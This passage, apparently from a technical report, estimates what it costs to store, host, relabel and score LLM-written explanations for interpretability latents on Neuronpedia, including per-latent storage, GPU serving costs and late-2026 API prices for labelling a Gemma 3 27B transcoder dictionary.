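| Histogram | 50 bars × 8 bytes | 400 | 6.5 GB |
| Explanation | 100 characters, plus explainer, prompt and date | 200 | 3.3 GB |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | 20 × 8 bytes | 160 | 2.6 GB |
| Similar latents | 10 × 8 bytes | 80 | 1.3 GB |
| Total | | 17,224 | 280 GB |

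The passages account for 89 percent of the total and take up 77 times as much space as the explanations.

Neuronpedia's own data takes up more space. In March 2025, Neuronpedia stored about 4 TB for 60 million latents, or 67 kB each, with about 50 activations per latent. If each activation record covers a 128-token passage, this is about 10 bytes per token. Storing tokens and values as text instead of compact numbers could explain the larger size. At 67 kB per latent, the Gemma 3 27B set would need 1.1 TB.

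A catalogue could also store the passages in much less space, because they repeat. If 16.25 million latents each keep 20 passages from a corpus of 24,576 prompts, the size Neuronpedia uses for some dictionaries, the average prompt appears in the database 13,000 times. The catalogue could store each prompt once and, for each latent's passages, keep only the prompt numbers and the nonzero values. With five such values per passage, at three bytes each, the 20 passages would take about 400 bytes instead of 15,360. The search vector would then be the largest item. But the site would have to reassemble each passage when someone opens a page, and anyone who downloads the data would also need the corpus.

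Storing shorter passages also saves space. Neuronpedia's newer prompts give the explainer only 24 tokens around each peak, and 20 passages of that length take up 2.9 kB. But a person reading the page would lose the surrounding text, which sometimes explains why the latent fired.

### How much Neuronpedia holds

*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), by the site's founder, Johnny Lin, gives the fullest count. It lists more than 60 million latents and similar units from 11 models, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion activations. That is roughly five explanations for every six latents, but some latents have more than one, so the share with a label must be lower.

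In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced more than 64 million latents from Gemma Scope 2, across ten Gemma 3 models, in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. The team was still uploading activating text and labels for some of them. With the earlier 60 million, this makes at least 124 million latents, unless Neuronpedia has removed some. Its *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons from ten models.

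These counts are hard to reconcile with the home page, where Neuronpedia advertises "five+ terabytes" of data and a search over 50 million latents. At 67 kB each, 124 million latents would take up 8.3 TB. Either the home page is out of date or the newer latents have fewer passages. Neuronpedia has not published a newer count of explanations.

The explainers have changed several times. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the early labels, and GPT-4o mini later labelled the Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries. Neuronpedia also lists labels that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 nano and o3 wrote using one of the site's own prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, is the explainer for Gemma 3 27B and for a Neuronpedia dictionary of Gemma 4 31B.

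People have written very few of the 50 million labels. Neuronpedia began in 2023 with a game in which players explained neurons. It collected more than 10,000 explanations, equal to 0.02 percent of that total, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

With this many labels, nobody checks each one before it goes into the database. Neuronpedia's page for *np_acts-logits-general*, the prompt used on Gemma 3, shows 20 recent labels. Most are short, such as "browser developer tools" and "HB abbreviation". But the label for latent 262094 at layer 5 is several thousand characters of the explainer's reasoning, which breaks off before an answer. The explainer's notes include a 20-word limit, so a program could have caught this by counting words. Without such a check, the catalogue's operator pays for the extra output, and the search vector represents the reasoning instead of the latent.

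### Stored pages and live servers

Most of what visitors see was computed in advance, so serving it requires no GPU. Action Atlas, another site for browsing latents, runs entirely from saved files and doesn't need the dictionary's weights. On Neuronpedia, visitors could browse the latents of Gemma 3 1B while live testing was switched off for that model (Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-1b*).

Neuronpedia's documentation and posts don't include its hosting costs, so the estimates here depend on assumed prices. Suppose bulk storage costs 2 cents per GB per month and the faster disks for a database cost 20 cents. The 280 GB for Gemma 3 27B would then cost about $6 a month as files or $56 in a database, and 5 TB would cost $100 or $1,000.

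Turning 16.25 million labels into vectors for the search index costs about $160, at ten tokens per label and a dollar per million tokens. Searching also requires a live embedding service to convert each query into a vector. Neuronpedia uses an OpenAI model for this, so a private copy of the site without an OpenAI key returns no search results. Switching to another embedding model would mean converting every label again, because vectors from different models aren't comparable.

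**Exports.** Requesting the data for all 16.25 million latents one at a time would take 19 days at ten requests per second. Neuronpedia therefore offers bulk files, partly "to avoid hammering our server" (*API and Exports*). At an assumed nine cents per GB of outgoing traffic, downloading all 5 TB once costs $450, which is more than the cost of storing the files for four months.

Loading the data into a private copy is also slow. According to the setup guide, one GPT-2 Small dictionary of about 25,000 latents can take up to an hour. At that rate, 16.25 million latents would take nearly four weeks. The import can't resume after an interruption, so the guide recommends starting with a single dictionary.

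Neuronpedia has to run the subject model on new text to test whether a latent also fires on a phrase that isn't in the stored passages. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, the site's launch post, calls these live tests a crucial way to check a researcher's beliefs about a latent, because the strongest examples can be misleading.

The expense comes from keeping the model loaded. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 GB, so it fits on one 80 GB card. Renting that card at the 2024 rate of $1.79 per hour costs about $1,300 a month. Running the model on 100 tokens takes about a twentieth of a second and costs a few thousandths of a cent. But if visitors run only 1,000 tests in a month, the average cost is $1.30 per test.

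Testing one latent requires only that latent's row of the encoder, which is 11 kB. Finding the most active latents anywhere in the model requires all 62 encoders, which take up another 175 GB. Together with the model, they nearly fill the memory of three cards, so the site would probably need a fourth, bringing the total to $5,200 a month. The site could load the encoders in groups to save memory, but visitors would wait longer.

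Neuronpedia runs a separate server for each live model and saves results to reduce the load. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site stores the activations from live searches and from steering, in which a visitor adjusts latents to change the model's output. Saved results reopen instantly, while recomputing one would take about ten seconds, or longer when the GPUs are busy. The site doesn't save tests of single latents because they use little GPU time.

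Faster software also lets one GPU serve more visitors, although an idle GPU costs just as much as before. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, describes the engine that now runs the site's live tools. The engine's own developer claims more than 40 times the throughput of the standard Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model. The engine comes with a tool that picks the smallest GPU setup a model will fit on, which saves money even when there is little traffic.

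Visitors can also request a new explanation from a latent's page. With the call lengths and prices used earlier, writing an explanation costs about a tenth of a cent and testing it on 100 passages costs 1.8 cents. A thousand scored requests a day would cost about $580 a month, less than half the price of one card.

### Who pays

The site is free to use and has no advertisements. Decode Research operates it, with the nonprofit Ashgro as fiscal sponsor, and in January 2025 Decode had no plans to make money from the site. The home page lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Decode also collects donations from the public.

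These funders' costs depend more on the number of live GPUs than on the number of latents. If ten models each occupied one A100 all month, the GPUs would cost $13,000, while storing 5 TB in a database with a second copy as files would cost about $1,100. Neuronpedia doesn't say how many GPUs it runs. Some of its models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, need more than one. That model's weights take up 140 GB at two bytes per weight.

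If the money ran out, the labels could remain available after the live tests stopped. The code and data have an open licence, and anyone can download the exports and host them without a GPU.

### Replacing old labels

A label's quality depends on the explainer and prompt that produced it, and both have improved since the first large dictionaries. In June 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a prompt that produces shorter labels and works better on latents that mainly predict the next token. Five months later, the site had another prompt, designed for models that reason before answering.

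The team used the November prompt to relabel only selected dictionaries. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* lists their layers, such as 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The dictionaries' widths add up to at most 1.59 million latents, under 3 percent of the 60 million the site had in March.

At the $1,113 per million calculated earlier, writing 1.59 million new labels costs about $1,800. Scoring each on 100 passages would add $29,000. For 50 million labels, writing costs about $56,000 and scoring would add $910,000. Replacing a catalogue's labels every year or two is therefore much easier to afford if the new labels aren't scored.

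The project can first test whether the new labels are better. Explaining 500 random latents again and testing the old and new labels on the same 100 passages costs about $19. If the new labels are better only for certain layers or kinds of latent, the project can replace only the old labels for those.

Neuronpedia can keep the old label when it adds a new one. For latent 505 at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, it shows both GPT-3.5 Turbo's "keywords related to the term 'key'" and a longer label by GPT-4o mini about places and species with "Key" in their names. An extra label and its search vector take up about 1.2 kB, and keeping the old label lets readers find it when earlier research refers to it.

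The promoted tokens include "words", "hole", "pad", "stroke" and "boards", so the latent seems to help the model complete words such as "keyhole" and "keypad". Neither label mentions this. Relabelling with a newer prompt that includes promoted tokens could capture it, using data already in the catalogue.

**Reusing the passages.** The explainer needs only the stored text and values, so relabelling doesn't require running the subject model again. The money saved depends on the size of the corpus. Collecting 3.1 million tokens again for all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would take about two hours on an A100, or six hours and about $11 with the usual allowance for slower real runs. Neuronpedia's software is slower. Its guide gives 30 minutes to a few hours per dictionary, and at three hours each, 62 layers would cost $330. With a corpus of 1.5 billion tokens, the rerun would cost at least $1,700,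 enough to pay for storing the 250 GB of passages as files for 28 years.

Saved passages also let people without GPUs write new labels, and ensure that old and new explainers work from the same evidence. But some pipelines need more than 20 passages. Paulo and colleagues use 140 activating examples of 32 tokens for each latent, which take up 27 kB, nearly twice the space of 20 longer passages.

Scoring also requires passages where the latent doesn't fire. For a latent that fires on 0.001 percent of tokens, almost any passage works, since at most about one in 800 passages of 128 tokens contains a firing. A latent that fires on 1 percent of tokens could fire in most passages, so the project should save some passages where it doesn't during the first run. If the catalogue stores each prompt only once, each of these passages adds only four bytes.

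## The whole bill for one large dictionary

Labelling all 16.25 million transcoder latents of Gemma 3 27B and testing each label on 100 passages would cost about $15,700 with a small hosted model at late-2026 prices. The same work would cost about $1.26 million with a frontier model. In both cases, the tests make up 94 percent of the bill, and collecting the passages costs less than $50.

### Tokens and assumptions

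The estimate assumes one explainer call and one detection test per latent. For call lengths, it uses EleutherAI's measurements for explanations and Paulo and colleagues' counts for detection.

```
explanation input     16.25 million ×    963  =   15.6 billion tokens
explanation output    16.25 million ×     30  =    0.5 billion
detection input       16.25 million × 17,000  =  276.3 billion
detection output      16.25 million ×    240  =    3.9 billion
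```

The total also assumes that every latent fires often enough to supply its passages. Some won't, so it is an upper limit for this plan. However, newer models may split the same text into more tokens than the models of 2024 did, which would raise the total. Running the whole process on 1,000 latents costs about a dollar with a small model and gives the true counts.

### Late-2026 prices

The table shows what these tokens would cost with a small Claude model, a frontier Claude model and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The Claude rates come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the gpt-oss-120b rates come from DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing*. Anthropic halves its prices for batches, which are large sets of requests that it can process when it has spare capacity.

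| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | List price | Batch | Batch and caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $31,400 | $15,700 | $6,700 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.10 / $0.70 | $32,300 | none listed | none listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2.51 million | $1.26 million | $476,000 |

OpenAI charges the same list prices for its own small and frontier models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Astra, but its discounts work differently. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, background requests cost 30 percent less if they can wait two hours and 40 percent less if they can wait eight. Labelling with Luna at the 40 percent discount would cost about $18,800.

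The last column assumes that the opening of every call is already cached, so its tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price for Haiku and a fortieth for Fable. But providers cache only openings above a minimum length. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* gives the minimum as 512 tokens for Opus 5, and 1,024 or 4,096 for two earlier Opus models. The repeated opening is 595 tokens in a detection call and 397 in an explanation call, so both could miss the discount on some models.

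A project can get around the minimum length for caching by adding worked examples to the prompt. If the minimum is 1,024 tokens, an opening padded to that length costs as much as 102 ordinary tokens, compared with 595 for the short, uncached version. With Haiku, the total would be about $7,400, compared with $6,700 if the short version could be cached. Even with a minimum of 4,096 tokens, the padded prompt would be slightly cheaper than the uncached one.

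For an open model, the choice of host can affect the cost more than any discount. Llama 3.3 70B is the closest successor to the scorer that Paulo and colleagues used. Maxim AI, which republishes other companies' prices, lists DeepInfra's rates for a version of it as $0.10 for input and $0.32 for output. The whole job would cost $30,600 at those rates. DigitalOcean's *Gradient™ AI Inference Hub Pricing* lists $0.65 for both, which would raise the total to $193,000. In October 2025, Modular advertised batch rates that would cut it to $15,900.

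At 2024 prices, detection alone would have cost about $96,000 with Llama 3.1 70B and $894,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same work would cost $14,800 with Haiku 5.5, run in batches.

The earlier $1.5 million estimate for this dictionary also covered fuzzing. Adding fuzzing would raise the Haiku total to about $33,000. Nobody has published a test of Haiku 5.5 as a scorer for latents, so a project should first compare it with a stronger model on a few hundred latents.

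### Running the scorer on one's own GPUs

A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. The estimate below assumes, as before, that an A100 performs 100 trillion operations per second, 32 percent of its rated maximum. It uses the 2024 rate of $1.79 per hour.

| Work for detection | A100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 billion input tokens | 107,000 | $192,000 |
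| Only the 83 billion that don't repeat | 32,000 | $58,000 |
| Writing 3.9 billion output tokens | 15,000 | $27,000 |

The last row assumes a tenth of the normal speed, because producing output is slower. With caching, the total is about 47,000 hours and $85,000, nearly three times the cost of detection at DeepInfra's price. A hundred cards would need about 20 days.

The job could easily take longer than the estimated 47,000 hours. EleutherAI measured 4.29 seconds per scoring call for a 70B model on one RTX A6000, a smaller card than an A100. At that speed, this job's 325 million calls would take 387,000 hours, or 44 years. Based on the token counts, the card performed only about 2 trillion useful operations per second, probably because it handled one call at a time. The 47,000-hour estimate holds only if the software runs many calls at once.

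The estimate is also close to one hosted price. Without caching, it is $0.70 per million input tokens, and DigitalOcean charges $0.65 for Llama 3.3 70B. DeepInfra charges $0.10, which suggests that a company with newer cards and better software can run the model for much less. A group renting A100s at the 2024 rate would save money by paying for a hosted model instead. Using its own cards makes sense if they would otherwise sit idle, or if it needs the token probabilities that all-at-once simulation uses.

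### Collecting the passages

Gemma 3 27B needs 54 billion operations per token, and the encoders of its 62 transcoders need another 175 billion. At the same 32 percent utilisation, ten million tokens therefore take 6.4 hours on one A100 and cost $11.

Tripling the time, as before, to allow for slower real runs gives 19 hours and $34. Even at a slow rate of three hours per transcoder for every 3 million tokens, based on Neuronpedia's setup guide, the cost would be about $1,100, or 7 percent of the Haiku bill.

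Neuronpedia used more text for this dictionary than for the ones described earlier. It lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or 122 million tokens, from two collections of chats, LMSYS and OASST1. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from the same collections to tune the dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma. Using the same sources should help rare latents fire, though the chats may not activate latents that respond to text unlike a conversation. Collecting activations from all 122 million tokens would cost $139 by the basic arithmetic, or $416 if the time is tripled.

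Storage hardly changes the total, at between $6 and $56 a month.

### Changing one choice at a time

The next table starts from the $15,700 plan, which uses Haiku 5.5 at batch prices without caching, 100 passages per label and a corpus of 10 million tokens. Each row changes one thing.

| Choice | Changed to | Total | Times the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages scored per label | 10 | $2,400 | 0.15 |
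| | none | $940 | 0.06 |
| Scoring method | embedding, on an A100 | $1,700 | 0.11 |
| | detection and fuzzing | $32,700 | 2.1 |
| | simulation, token by token | $594,000 | 38 |
| Explainer | Claude Fable 5.2 | $87,200 | 5.5 |
| Explainer's prompt | 40 examples, 2,500 tokens | $17,000 | 1.1 |
| Scorer | Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.18 million | 75 |
| Scorer's reasoning | 459 output tokens per call | $52,000 | 3.3 |
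| Caching | used on every call | $6,700 | 0.43 |
| Corpus | 122 million tokens | $16,100 | 1.02 |
| | 1.5 billion tokens | $20,800 | 1.3 |
| Latents labelled | 10 percent | $1,600 | 0.10 |

The scorer's price affects the total most. Replacing Haiku with Fable multiplies the total by 75, while using Fable only to write the explanations multiplies it by 5.5. A group that wants a frontier model's help would therefore do better to use it only for explanations. But in the 2024 tests, moving from Llama 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet only slightly improved explaining and scoring, so it is worth trying Fable on a sample before paying $72,000 for its labels.

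Reducing the number of scored passages saves the most money. Labelling every latent without scoring any labels costs $940. Scoring each label on ten passages raises the total to $2,400, though the scores of individual latents would be unreliable. Labelling only a tenth of the latents and running the full test on each of those costs $1,600.

The scorer writes only 12 tokens per call, so output is a small part of the bill, but reasoning would quickly increase it. Each call has 850 input tokens, and Haiku's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, so output costs more than input above 850 / 5 = 170 output tokens per call. Caching reduces the input cost to that of 315 ordinary input tokens, which lowers the threshold to 63 output tokens.

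The judge in the protein study wrote an average of 459 tokens, the figure used in the table. At that length, output makes up 72 percent of the Haiku total. For Fable, output of that length would raise the batch price of the whole job from $1.26 million to $4.2 million.

Customers can't turn off reasoning in some models. The reasoning settings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, run from low to max. Google includes thinking tokens in the output price of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is $2.50 per million, more than eight times its input price. For that model, output costs more than uncached input once a call produces about 100 output tokens.

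With the tripled time, collecting activations costs about $3.40 per million tokens of text. It would overtake detection as the largest cost only with a corpus of more than 4.3 billion tokens. If the project doesn't score its labels, collection would become the largest cost at about 265 million tokens.

With 10 million tokens, collection is the largest cost when labelling and scoring fewer than about 35,000 latents. But the whole job then costs less than $70, so there's little reason to economise on text.

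### Whether to wait for lower prices

Prices for some kinds of model have fallen sharply. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)*, and Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much. OpenAI has cut the price of its small models by less. On Flex, a slower service at half the standard price, a million input tokens cost $0.10 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.05 with GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 percent less than GPT-6 Astra.

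Small-model prices have fallen less over a longer period. In a 2025 price list, Anthropic charged $0.25 per million input tokens for Haiku 3 and $0.80 for Haiku 3.5. The price of a Haiku model rose fourfold between versions 3 and 4.5 before it fell tenfold. EleutherAI's 2024 estimate for GPT-4o mini implies prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The whole job would have cost $46,400 at those rates, so the list price of the cheapest hosted option has fallen by only about a third since 2024.

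The much larger fall in the cost of detection, from $894,000 to $14,800, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-priced model from 2024, with Haiku 5.5, a small model from 2026, at a batch discount. The price of the same work has fallen that much only if Haiku 5.5 scores labels at least as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Sonnet's input price has dropped only from $3 to $2.

Prices can also go up. Google plans to double the price of one Gemini model on 1 January 2027, from $0.75 to $1.50 for input and from $3.75 to $7.50 for output.

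Token price is a disputed measure of cost, because a stronger model can cost more per token and still be cheaper per task if it finishes in fewer steps or with fewer failed attempts. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should compare the price of a completed task (quoted by CloudZero).

This argument is weak for detection. The scorer has to read the same passages whichever model is used, and it answers each call once, so Fable can't make up for costing 80 times as much per token as Haiku by taking fewer steps. A better explainer could save some money if it replaced a method that writes and tests many candidate labels, but explanations are a small part of this bill.

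However, the cost per task may fall more slowly than the price per token, because newer models write more. This should affect labelling fairly little as long as the scorer gives short answers. But if a project moved from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 and the new scorer wrote 459 tokens per call instead of 12, a million calls would cost $315 instead of $910. The cost of the task would fall by a factor of 2.9, although the price per token fell by a factor of ten.

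If token prices halve in the next year and the answers stay short, waiting would save $7,800 on the Haiku plan and about $630,000 on the Fable plan. Having the labels a year earlier is probably worth more than $7,800 to a group that needs them, but saving $630,000 is a good reason to delay or to choose a cheaper scorer.

Lower prices would save the most on detection, which now costs $14,800. A project can therefore get most of the benefit of waiting by postponing detection and writing all the explanations now, for about $900.
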